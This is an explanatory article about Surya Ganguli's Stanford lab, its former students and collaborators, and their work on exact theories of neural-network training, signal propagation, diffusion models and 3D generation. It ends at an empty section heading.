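# Surya Ganguli's influence: his students, his collaborators and the ideas they carried on

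## The lab, its people and where they went

Surya Ganguli is an associate professor of applied physics at Stanford University, where he has run the Neural Dynamics and Computation Lab since January 2012. The lab uses mathematics from physics to study networks of neurons in brains and the artificial networks behind current AI systems. People who trained or visited there have gone on to Google, Anthropic, Meta and Databricks, and to universities. A 2015 paper from this group introduced the diffusion model, a program that generates images or other data by learning to undo the gradual addition of noise.

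Ganguli came to neuroscience from string theory. His curriculum vitae, *Surya Ganguli*, which runs to late 2022, lists bachelor's degrees in physics, mathematics and computer science from MIT, all from 1998, and a PhD in theoretical physics from Berkeley in October 2004. His thesis was about how spacetime might emerge from a more basic algebraic description. He then spent a little over seven years as a postdoctoral fellow in theoretical neuroscience at the University of California, San Francisco. During that time he wrote several papers with the physicist Haim Sompolinsky on how long a network of neurons can hold a trace of a past input. Stanford hired him in January 2012 and gave him tenure in 2020.

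Ganguli has also held two industry posts while a professor. He spent one day a week at Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning group, from February 2017 to March 2020, and in June 2020 he joined the AI research lab at Facebook (now Meta) as a research scientist. Both posts have ended, according to the biography in Schmidt Sciences' *Surya Ganguli*, which accompanies a fellowship he won in 2025. He is now also an associate director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI and a venture partner at the investment firm General Catalyst.

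### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, commonly one that turns every negative sum into zero. A layer thus turns a list of inputs x into φ(Wx), where W is the table of weights and φ is the nonlinear function. A deep network has many such layers.

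The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples, for instance the average squared gap between its outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce it. For every weight w, the training program works out the slope of the loss L with respect to that weight, then takes a small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the step size. In practice, the program estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the steps noisy. This version is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

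A network with one weight, w, and one training example shows what it means to solve such a process exactly. If the input is 1 and the right answer is 2, the output is w and the loss is ½(w − 2)², which has slope w − 2. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step takes w to 0.2, and every later step removes a tenth of the remaining gap between w and 2. After t steps the gap is 2 × 0.9^t, so we can calculate w at any step without running the training.

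Initialization is the choice of starting values for the weights, which are normally random. Suppose the toy network has two weights in a row, so that its output is their product. The slope for each weight then contains the other weight as a factor. If both weights start at zero, neither ever changes, and if both start very small, training is slow for a long time before it speeds up. In a deep network, a poor starting point can prevent learning altogether, which is why some of the lab's best-known work concerns signal propagation, the way inputs change as they pass through the layers of an untrained network.

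### Solving a simple case first

Daniel Kunin, a former PhD student of Ganguli's, compared designing neural networks to designing bridges in a 2026 interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds research on the theory of deep learning. Engineers decide directly what a bridge will be, whereas the designer of a neural network picks the data, architecture, initialization and learning rate, and a long training process turns those choices into a finished model. Predicting the result requires a theory of that process. Kunin argued for borrowing from physics, since training moves a model through the space of its possible weights and physicists have studied motion for centuries.

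Ganguli's group mainly borrows a way of working from physics. Physicists can seldom solve the equations for a real material exactly, so they solve a simpler system that keeps the feature they care about, then check whether its predictions hold for the material. The lab's most influential simple system is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear step between them.

*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, a 2023 paper by Kunin, Ganguli and colleagues, examines why a network's weights keep moving long after its performance has stopped improving, and why the distance they cover grows as a power of the number of steps. The group replaced the separate steps of SGD with a continuous equation that physicists use for a particle with inertia, subject to friction and random kicks. They then solved this equation exactly for linear regression, where the model is only a weighted sum of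 its inputs. The solution showed that the late movement is governed by a modified loss, rather than the original one, and by circulating currents that make the weights oscillate. According to the abstract on Ganguli's Stanford University profile, the group found the predicted behaviour in ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, trained on a large collection of photographs. That is a real test, though of one fairly small network, and the paper leaves any improvement to training methods for later work.

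An exact solution can also mislead if its simplifying assumptions leave out something important, and only a comparison with realistic cases can show whether they do. Landau, Mel and Ganguli ran into this problem in another 2023 paper, on how noise distorts a large table of data. The established theory assumes that the table grows without limit while the number of independent patterns hidden in it stays fixed. For tables about 1,000 entries across, it was already inaccurate with as few as ten patterns. So the three solved the case in which the number of patterns grows along with the table, and the resulting formulas removed noise considerably better.

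### Students, visitors and co-authors

The people in the table below had quite different ties to the lab, which affects how much of their later work one can trace to it.

According to an undated copy of Ben Poole's personal homepage, Poole did a PhD under Ganguli and leads a Google DeepMind team that works on generating 3D media. Poole's older Google staff page still lists Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. Kunin also did a Stanford PhD under Ganguli and is now a postdoc at Berkeley, where Mike DeWeese and Peter Bartlett host him.

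*Mansheej Paul*, a résumé from about late 2024, likewise lists Ganguli as Paul's PhD adviser and describes a move to the data company Databricks in 2023. Paul's doctoral papers deal partly with which training examples a network needs. Paul continued to work on training data at Databricks, putting together the data mixture for the company's language model DBRX.

Andrew Saxe had four PhD advisers: the cognitive scientist James McClelland, Ganguli, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and Christoph Schreiner. All four appear in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Professor Andrew Saxe announced 2025 Blavatnik Awards UK finalist*, a notice from the London institute where Saxe now works. The prize's profile, Blavatnik Awards' *Andrew M. Saxe*, lists only McClelland, but Saxe wrote the best-known papers from his time at Stanford with both McClelland and Ganguli. Saxe then went to Harvard to work with Sompolinsky,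 Ganguli's co-author from the San Francisco years, and later moved to Oxford and then University College London.

Niru Maheswaranathan built network models of the retina during a PhD supervised by Ganguli and the neurobiologist Stephen Baccus. In one model, published in 2023, the internal units closely matched retinal cells that the team had recorded separately and not used to fit the model. Stanford Bio-X, which funded part of the PhD, lists a later job at Facebook Reality Labs, working on neural interfaces. The entry is undated, and Maheswaranathan's current job is unconfirmed.

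Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, first author of the 2015 diffusion paper, was never Ganguli's student. He came to Ganguli's lab after completing his PhD in 2012 at Berkeley, in the lab of Bruno Olshausen. Neurotree's *Jascha Sohl-Dickstein* page lists DeWeese as a second adviser. His speaker biography at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, lists him as a visiting scholar in Ganguli's lab before he joined Google. The host of his 2025 talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* introduced him as a research scientist at Anthropic and called his time at Stanford a postdoc, but the ICLR biography is probably the better guide to his formal title there.

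Neurotree's *Surya Ganguli, Ph.D* is the source for four others' ties to Ganguli. It lists Aran Nayebi and Alex Williams as graduate students and Friedemann Zenke and Hidenori Tanaka as postdocs. Users edit this academic family tree, so its dates may be unreliable. Most of Nayebi's papers with Ganguli also include the Stanford neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, which again suggests shared influence.

The evidence linking Ben Sorscher to Ganguli is mainly their joint papers. ML Anthology's *Sorscher, Ben* lists four conference papers, three of them with Ganguli, and the two kept publishing together until at least 2024. Sorscher led the work on grid cells, neurons that help an animal keep track of its position, and the 2022 paper on data pruning, the removal of training examples that a model can do without. No source confirms Sorscher's current position or a move to OpenAI. Stanislav Fort is also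 a co-author with no confirmed formal position in the lab.

Mason Kamb is still at Stanford. Kamb started there in September 2022, according to Kamb's *Curriculum Vitae*, after two years at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute in San Francisco. Stanford Electrical Engineering's *Surya Ganguli's research uncovers how AI creates* (July 2025) describes Kamb as a PhD student in physics.

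In the table, "unconfirmed" means that neither the person's own page nor an employer's has confirmed the post.

| Person | Tie to the lab | Main work with Ganguli | Later posts | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Saxe | PhD student; four advisers | Exact solutions for deep linear networks (2014); theory of semantic development (2019) | Harvard, Oxford, University College London | Professorial research fellow, University College London (early 2025) |
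| Ben Poole | PhD student | What depth adds to a network (2016, 2017) | Google Brain, Google DeepMind | Research scientist, Google DeepMind (undated, 2023 or later) |
| Jascha Sohl-Dickstein | Visiting scholar; PhD from Berkeley | Diffusion models (2015); signal propagation (2016, 2017) | Google, Anthropic | Research scientist, Anthropic (August 2025) |
| Niru Maheswaranathan | PhD student, shared with Stephen Baccus | Diffusion models (2015); models of the retina (2016, 2023) | Facebook Reality Labs | Facebook Reality Labs (undated); present post unconfirmed |
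| Ben Sorscher | Co-author; formal tie unconfirmed | Grid cells (2019, 2022); data pruning (2022) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Daniel Kunin | PhD student | Symmetry in training (2021); late behaviour of SGD (2023) | Berkeley | Postdoc, Berkeley (2026) |
| Mansheej Paul | PhD student | Finding important training examples (2021); in-context learning (2023) | Databricks | Research scientist, Databricks (about late 2024) |
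| Aran Nayebi | Graduate student, 2016–2022 | Network models of the visual system (2018, 2022) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Hidenori Tanaka | Postdoc, 2018–2019 | Removing weights from networks without using data (2020) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Friedemann Zenke | Postdoc, 2015–2017 | Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones (2017) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Alex Williams | Graduate student from 2016 | Finding patterns in brain recordings (2018, 2019) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
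| Stanislav Fort | Co-author | Geometry of the loss (2019, 2020) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Mason Kamb | PhD student at Stanford | Theory of creativity in diffusion models (2025) | None yet | PhD student, Stanford (July 2025) |

### The Simons Collaboration

Since August 2025 Ganguli has also directed a much wider group, the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation. The Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy that supports mathematics and basic science, funds it. The group plans to treat AI as a complex physical system and work out how the structure of data, the course of training and the design of a network combine to produce abilities such as reasoning and creativity. A notice from a member lab at Harvard University, *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation*, also lists improving large networks as an aim.

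Collaborations of this type receive up to $2 million a year for four years, with a possible three-year extension. Split evenly among the director and the 16 other principal investigators, that would be at most about $118,000 each per year. That might pay for a young researcher in each group, but it would not pay for training large models, so the collaboration will have to rely on theory, small experiments and models that others have built.

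The principal investigators besides Ganguli are:

- Yasaman Bahri and Maissam Barkeshli (University of Maryland)
- Miranda Cheng (Academia Sinica, Taiwan)
- Michael Douglas and Cengiz Pehlevan (Harvard)
- James Halverson (Northeastern)
- Julia Kempe and Yann LeCun (New York University)
- Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová (École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne)
- Alexander Maloney (Syracuse)
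- Brice Ménard and Matthieu Wyart (Johns Hopkins)
- Irina Rish (University of Montreal)
- Bernd Rosenow (Leipzig)
- Eva Silverstein (Stanford)

Few of them had published with Ganguli before. Bahri and Ganguli wrote a 2020 review of the statistical mechanics of deep learning with Sohl-Dickstein and three others. LeCun and Ganguli both signed a 2023 article calling for more research between neuroscience and AI, but it had 27 authors and is weak evidence of a working relationship. Pehlevan is connected to Ganguli through Ganguli's former student Paul, with whom he and others wrote a 2024 paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as the model grows. Ganguli's publication lists up to 2024 contain no joint paper with Pehlevan or with any of the other 13.

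## Exact theories of how networks learn, 2013 to 2026

When a deep network trains, its error often stays flat for a long time, falls sharply and then goes flat again. By 2013 researchers had seen this in many simulations but could not calculate when the drops would come. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out the timing for deep linear networks.

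A deep linear network can compute only what a single layer can, because multiplying by two tables of weights in turn is the same as multiplying by one combined table. The extra layer still changes how the network trains, and these changes must come from depth alone.

### The deep linear solution

The smallest such network has two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, and turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x. Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, so the network only has to learn the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this table into independent modes. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how much of the data it accounts for.

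For suitable starting weights the modes do not interfere with one another, and each behaves like the toy network with two weights in a row. Call the two weights u and v and their product a. The network has fully learned the mode when a = s. With small steps, gradient descent gives

τ du/dt = v(s − a)  and  τ dv/dt = u(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. If u and v start out equal, a reasonable approximation when both are small, the two equations combine into one:

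τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a itself is a factor, and slow at the end because the gap s − a closes. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a(0))

The network reaches the halfway point, a = s/2, at time (τ/2s) · ln(s/a(0) − 1). If two modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both start at a(0) = 0.001, the strong mode gets halfway at about 1.04τ and the weak one at about 3.45τ. By 1.6τ the network has learned 99% of the strong mode but only about 2% of the weak one. Almost nothing seems to happen from then until nearly 2.4τ, when the weak mode reaches 10%. A single-layer network has no such pause and gets halfway on both modes at about 0.69τ.

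Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 items, each with 1,000 features. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed it closely, and networks with a nonlinear step did too, with some delay. The researchers warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depended on the task. A nonlinear network with small weights is nearly linear at first, so they expected the formula to describe early training well and become less accurate later.

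### Why children learn broad categories first

McClelland had long used simulated nonlinear networks to model how children acquire knowledge. Children generally tell animals from plants before they tell birds from fish, and their ideas can stay fixed for a long time and then change abruptly. Simulated networks showed the same patterns, but it was hard to tell which properties of the network or the data were responsible. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018; published in PNAS in 2019) used the linear solution to identify them.

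In their simplest example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One strong mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. More generally, they generated data by passing features down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations, and calculated that broader splits have larger values of s. Since learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, a deep linear network has to learn the broad categories first.

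The same mathematics explains why the network, partway through training, mistakenly predicts that a salmon can fly. It has learned that animals differ from plants, and one of its two animals flies, but it has not yet learned the mode that separates birds from fish. Children also hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. Saxe and colleagues proved that a single-layer network never makes this kind of error.

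They also derived a threshold below which a network cannot find a category. For example, among 1,000 objects with 1,600 features, a category of 40 objects that share 40 features is just large enough to find if the signal is about as strong as the noise.

The match with child development is qualitative, and psychologists have other explanations for the same findings. People name things fastest at a middle level, "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin", but when the model learns from simple tree-structured data, the broadest category always has the advantage. The middle level has the advantage only if the categories at that level differ unusually sharply from one another.

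### Signals in untrained networks

In the 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues also trained linear networks with up to 100 layers to recognize handwritten digits. When the starting weights were independent random numbers, training took longer as depth grew. When they formed random orthogonal matrices, which rotate a signal without stretching it, the number of training steps stayed about the same. Independent random weights also preserve the length of a typical signal, but over many layers they stretch signals enormously in a few directions and shrink them in the rest.

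Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, extended the question to nonlinear networks. They gave the weights a variance of σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in a layer, and studied layers so wide that random fluctuations average out. The size of an input then settles to a fixed value q, often within four layers. The similarity of two inputs takes about 20 layers to settle, and its fate depends on

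χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q · z)²]

Here φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function, z is a random number from a standard bell curve and E denotes an average. Each layer multiplies a small squared distance between two inputs by χ. If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and all inputs end up looking alike. If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, and nearly identical inputs drift apart. In the chaotic phase, a simple curve of inputs, such as a circle, becomes tangled, and its curvature grows exponentially with depth. Poole and colleagues proved that shallow networks cannot efficiently compute the functions that deep networks in this phase compute.

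A network that can represent complicated functions may still be impossible to train. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, found that the squared size of the gradient also changes by a factor of χ at each layer it passes back through. With χ = 0.9, a hundred layers shrink the squared gradient to about 0.00003 of its starting size, and with χ = 1.1 they multiply it by nearly 14,000. The gradient stays usable in very deep networks only when χ is near 1. Google researchers led the paper, with Ganguli and Sohl-Dickstein as co-authors.

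In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs fades over a typical number of layers ξ = −1/ln χ, which is about 9.5 for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, or about 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and 600 for χ = 0.99. This limit did not visibly depend on the images, the training method or the length of training. The group measured the factor of six but could not explain it. They were studying only whether a network could fit its training data, and the networks were right on just 55% of new photographs.

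Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, removes the boundary because two copies of the same input pass through different units and drift apart. Switching off just 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

### What survived in modern networks

Both 2016 papers assumed that every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. Others soon extended the analysis to convolutional, recurrent and residual networks, according to *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019), though still for very wide layers.

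The practical advice became less important because engineers had other ways to keep signals from fading. Normalization layers rescale the activity inside a network, and residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so a signal can bypass the layer. With these, σ_w² no longer has to put a network so close to the boundary. Theorists still use the method to study how strongly each layer of a residual network should contribute as depth grows. Dividing each contribution by the depth makes the signal change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by the square root of the depth makes it change randomly. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), it is not yet clear which case matters more.

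Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated where the boundary lies for networks of realistic width. If a distance randomly grows or shrinks by 10% in each layer, its average stays the same, but in most networks it shrinks, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A typical network therefore needs slightly larger weights than the 2016 theory prescribes. For one common setting, σ_w² must rise by about 8/N, where N is the width. In a network 64 units wide, the typical squared gradient after 96 layers was 8% of its original size on the old boundary and 83% on the corrected one. At a width of 4,096 the correction is only about 0.002, so it matters mainly for narrow, very deep networks without normalization or residual connections.

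### Lazy and rich learning

The 2016 theory describes a wide network before training. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that when such a network trains from the usual starting weights, each weight barely moves, but the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The network then behaves like linear regression on features that were fixed at the start. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues named this regime lazy in 2019. Other theorists found that scaling down the final layer more strongly forces the weights to move, so the network learns new features. This is called the rich regime.

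Simon and colleagues repeated one of Chizat's experiments with a network of 200 hidden units. When they multiplied its output by 30, the loss fell even though the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the features that had generated the data.

None of that work came from Ganguli's lab, but the 2013 equations contain a small version of the same contrast. Saxe and colleagues had noticed that u² − v² never changes during training. If we call this constant δ, the equation for one mode becomes

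τ da/dt = √(δ² + 4a²) · (s − a)

When δ = 0, this is the earlier equation, with its long pauses. When δ = 10 and the product starts near zero, the modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both reach half their final values at about 0.07τ, so the network no longer learns them in separate stages. The larger of the two weights hardly changes.

Kunin has worked on both parts of this result. In 2021 Kunin, Tanaka and colleagues found similar constants in nonlinear networks, including networks with normalization layers, and traced each one to a symmetry, a way of changing the weights without changing the output. *Get rich quick* (2024) is about the starting weights. Simon and colleagues cite it as evidence that these weights strongly affect which solution a deep linear network favors. In *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, including Kunin and Saxe, gave exact solutions for deep linear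 networks that cover both the lazy and rich regimes.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), also led by Kunin, presents a theory of how two-layer networks learn features. It is also one of several solvable models of networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. Saxe's line of work has also moved beyond purely linear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds a theory of nonlinear networks from linear modules whose training can be solved exactly.

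Work on the lazy and rich regimes also led to a practical rule for very wide networks. Signal propagation theory sets only the size of the starting weights, and Yann LeCun and colleagues had published the same scaling with width in 1998. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how the learning rate should also change with width so that features keep changing at a steady pace. Their method, maximal update parameterization (μP), lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. It is related to the ideas in the 2016 papers, but it did not come from Ganguli's lab.

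### Learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon, Kunin and 12 others, including Mason Kamb, argued that such results are the beginnings of a real scientific theory. They called it learning mechanics. The paper grew out of a week-long retreat that Simon organized in the Berkshires and Imbue paid for. Ganguli is not an author. Simon and colleagues present five lines of evidence:

1. Some simplified settings have exact solutions. One of the two main examples is the deep linear network, for which they call the work of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli canonical. The other is the linearized network of the lazy regime, which Jacot and others developed.
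2. Networks become simpler in extreme limits, such as infinite width. Poole and colleagues contributed an early study of wide networks before training. The theory of what happens during training came mostly from elsewhere.
3. Simple laws describe some overall measurements. Scaling laws are the best known. Another concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss. With learning rate η and the full dataset at every step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Neither discovery came from the lab, though the constants that Kunin and Tanaka studied also belong here.
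4. Theorists can separate the effects of different hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. The main success is μP.
5. Different networks often end up alike. Diffusion models with different architectures can produce nearly identical images from the same noise, and Kamb and Ganguli's theory of these models helps to explain why.

The lab's clearest contribution is therefore to the first line.

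Proponents of learning mechanics also think that a theory would make AI safer. Governments will probably need to regulate powerful AI, which is hard to do when nobody can describe the technology clearly. A theory could identify the quantities that matter. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the computations inside a trained network. Researchers in that field often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, or that only a few features are active at once. Learning mechanics might show when such assumptions hold and how the computations form during training. If AI systems take over much of the research on AI, people will need a theory they can understand in order to oversee that research.

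This is a reasonable case for funding the work, but so far it rests on expected benefits. None of the five lines includes an example of theory exposing or preventing dangerous behavior.

### Do the results apply to large language models?

The obvious objection is that these models are too simple to explain a large language model, which has billions of weights and trains on trillions of words. In *Quick paper review*, a reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, made a version of this objection, arguing that the field has mostly explained things that were already known and that engineers had called its academic theories useless in practice for language models. Even μP, the exception, could have come from experiments or rough reasoning. Learning mechanics is also not meant to uncover the particular algorithms inside a given network, which a safety audit would need.

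Simon and colleagues accept that a full theory of language models is a long way off. They reply that a partial theory can already be useful, as a chemist can use atomic theory without deriving every material from it. They point to μP, methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data, and new training algorithms. They also cite evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. In the Imbue interview, Simon said that companies used μP heavily around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The reviewer heard otherwise from engineers, and neither Simon nor the reviewer offered documents as evidence.

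The review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that training choices that work well for deep linear models can also work well for highly nonlinear ones, which is some evidence that lessons from linear networks carry over. But Simon and colleagues concede that the mathematics behind μP does not fully explain why it works at the widths people use. They also have no general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its data, as real networks are. The objection therefore succeeds against any claim to explain what a particular language model has learned, but it is much weaker against the claim that theory can help people train one.

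Scaling laws could provide a stronger test. They describe smooth curves, whereas the loss of a deep linear network falls in sudden drops. But many small S-shaped steps of different sizes could add up to a smooth curve, as a researcher in the field discusses in *Thoughts on learning mechanics*. If so, a good enough description of the data should predict how fast the loss falls. The same researcher has yet to find a satisfying theory of data. Simon and colleagues report that no method can reliably make this prediction in realistic settings, but they see progress in a 2026 paper by Francesco Cagnetta, Allan Raventós, Ganguli and Matthieu Wyart, which derives scaling laws from the statistics of natural language.

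## Two ideas that reached industry: diffusion models and data pruning

The lab's theories of training mostly explain networks that engineers were already using. Diffusion models were a new kind of program, and companies now use them to generate images, video and 3D objects. Data pruning came partly from theory, and two of the researchers behind it later worked on training data in industry.

### The 2015 diffusion paper

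A generative model of images has to give realistic images a high probability and all others a low one. One flexible approach is to rate every possible image and divide each rating by the sum of all the ratings, so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can calculate that sum for anything larger than a toy image. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) avoided the sum by building their model from a long chain of small steps, each of which is easy to calculate.

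The forward process gradually destroys an image. Each step shrinks every pixel value slightly and adds a little noise:

x(t) = √(1 − β) · x(t−1) + √β · ε

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, ε is a fresh random number from a standard bell curve for each pixel, and β is a small number that sets the amount of noise and can change from step to step. If β is always 0.02, about 36% of the original pixel value remains after 100 steps and 0.6% after 500, when the image is practically pure noise.

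To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and takes the steps in reverse. Undoing one large step would be hard, because many different images could have led to the same noisy one. But when β is small, the reverse step also approximately follows a bell curve, so a neural network only has to predict the curve's center and width at each step.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues trained the network to maximize a lower bound on the log probability of real data:

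K = −Σ D( q(x(t−1) | x(t), x(0)) ‖ p(x(t−1) | x(t)) ) + C

The sum runs over the steps and is averaged over training images and noise. The network's reverse step is p. Its target, q, is the distribution of the previous image given the noisy image and the original, x(0), which is known during training. D measures how far apart p and q are, and C depends only on the amount of noise at each step. Since D has an exact formula for bell curves, learning a distribution of images becomes a series of ordinary prediction problems.

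The bound draws heavily on statistical physics. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski showed how to calculate the difference in free energy between two states by averaging over many runs of a process that drives a system from one to the other. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues found the probability of an image in a similar way, by comparing the probabilities of forward and reverse paths and averaging over the forward ones. If the process is slow enough (quasi-static, in physicists' terms), the two kinds of path become equally probable and the bound becomes exact.

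The tests were small. On binary sequences with a 1 in every fifth place, the model scored −2.414 bits per sequence, close to the −2.322 of the true distribution. On artificial images of overlapping circles, it scored 1.489 bits per pixel, beating the previous record of 1.244. On handwritten digits it scored 317 bits, slightly behind the 325 of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to fool another. The model also filled in a missing square in photographs of bark, continuing a crack that entered from the side. An early version of the paper reported better results on small photographs, but the group corrected the figures because the model had partly learned that computers store pixel values as whole numbers.

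Sohl-Dickstein appears to have been the main inventor. He is the first author, the published code is in his account, and his ICLR biography describes him as "most (in)famous for inventing diffusion models". He had already published work with DeWeese in 2011 on training models whose probabilities cannot feasibly be summed. Khan Academy, an online education nonprofit where he was an academic resident, helped to fund him. It is less clear what Eric Weiss, Maheswaranathan and Ganguli each contributed. The group thanked Poole, who was not an author, for discussions and trained most of the models with an optimization method that Sohl-Dickstein, Poole and Ganguli had published in 2014.

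### How others made diffusion practical

Five years later, Ho, Jain and Abbeel showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) that diffusion models could produce high-quality images. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown this before. An idea from outside Ganguli's lab helped them do it.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, trained a network to estimate the score, the direction of change that increases an image's probability fastest. Their program starts from a random image and repeatedly moves it in that direction, adding some noise each time. This works badly when the network is trained on clean images, because realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images and the network has almost no examples elsewhere. They therefore added noise to the training images at many levels, trained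 one network to handle all the levels, and gradually lowered the noise while generating.

Ho and colleagues showed that the two approaches are closely related. They had their network look at a noisy image and predict the noise in it. The predicted noise, rescaled and with its sign reversed, is an estimate of the score. They also simplified the loss to the squared error of that prediction:

‖ε − ε̂(x(t), t)‖²

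Here ε is all the noise the program added to the original image, and ε̂ is the network's prediction of it. This loss puts less weight than the 2015 bound on removing very faint noise and more on the harder steps.

The change greatly improved the images. Researchers often measure image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using the internal activity of an image-recognition network, with lower scores being better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-pixel-wide photographs, the noise-predicting network had an FID of 13.51 with the full bound and 3.17 with the simpler loss. Song and Ermon's model had scored 25.32. The simpler loss gave slightly worse probabilities, the measure the 2015 paper had used.

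Sohl-Dickstein and Poole, both by then at Google Brain, returned to the subject with Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. Song did part of the work as an intern there. Ganguli was not an author. The group replaced the separate noise levels with a continuous process:

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

In this equation f is a steady drift, such as the shrinking of pixel values, g is the strength of the noise and dw is a tiny random kick. The reverse process, which a mathematician had derived in 1982, is nearly the same:

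dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² · s(x, t)] dt + g(t) dw

Time now runs backward, and the only unknown is the score, s. The 2019 and 2020 methods are special cases of this scheme. According to Bain Capital Ventures' *Diffusion Without Tears*, an investor's guide that accompanies interviews with the researchers, the simplicity of the reverse equation surprised Song and his coauthors.

With a deeper network and a better way of taking the reverse steps, Song and colleagues reached an FID of 2.20 on CIFAR-10, against 2.92 for the best comparable GAN. Their inception score, which rewards images that are both recognizable and varied, was 9.89 against the GAN's 9.83. They also generated faces 1,024 pixels across. A version with no randomness in its steps cut the number of times the network had to run by more than 90% with no visible loss of quality, but generation was still slower than with a GAN.

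Most of the gain in image quality thus came from outside the lab. The 2015 paper supplied the forward and reverse processes and the training bound, and Ho and colleagues built directly on them. The method has since spread beyond images. In June 2026 Google DeepMind announced DiffusionGemma, a text model it advertised as four times faster.

### From images to 3D objects

Training a diffusion model on 3D objects would take far more 3D data than exists. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) instead creates 3D objects using a diffusion model trained only on 2D images. Ajay Jain had also worked on the 2020 paper with Ho.

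DreamFusion represents an object as a small neural network that takes a point in space and returns its color and density. This network starts with random weights, and the program trains a new one for each caption. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random camera position and light.
2. Render the object from there as an image 64 pixels across.
3. Add noise to the image and have Imagen, Google's image generator, predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption.
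4. Subtract the real noise from the prediction, and use the difference to adjust the object's weights.

If the rendered image already fits the caption, the difference is close to zero on average. Otherwise it shows how each pixel should change. The group calls this score distillation sampling, and its gradient is

E[ w(t) · (ε̂ − ε) · ∂x/∂θ ]

where θ stands for the object's weights, x is the rendered image, w(t) sets how much each noise level counts and E is an average over noise levels and random noise. Imagen itself never changes. Since the camera moves every time, the object has to look right from all sides. An object takes 15,000 rounds, or about an hour and a half on four of Google's AI chips.

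The program also adds words such as "front view" or "back view" to the caption. Without them and the varied lighting, one test produced a dog with several faces. Poole and colleagues then removed the color from finished objects and had a separate model match each one to its caption. The model chose correctly 58.5% of the time for DreamFusion's objects, but did little better than chance for those from an earlier method, because that method mostly painted pictures on flat surfaces. DreamFusion sometimes did this too, and its objects lacked fine detail, had overly strong colors and varied little from one attempt to the next. *Magic3D* (2022) added detail by making a rough object first and refining it with a higher-resolution image model.

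Poole's group at Google DeepMind is called GenMedia 3D. ML Anthology's *Poole, Ben* lists later papers on making 3D models of a particular subject, reconstructing scenes using a diffusion model, and filling in missing video frames. Google has also used generative AI to make 3D views of products for online shoppers. Google Research's *Bringing 3D shoppable products online with generative AI* thanks Poole but credits the work to others.

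### Why diffusion models do not simply copy

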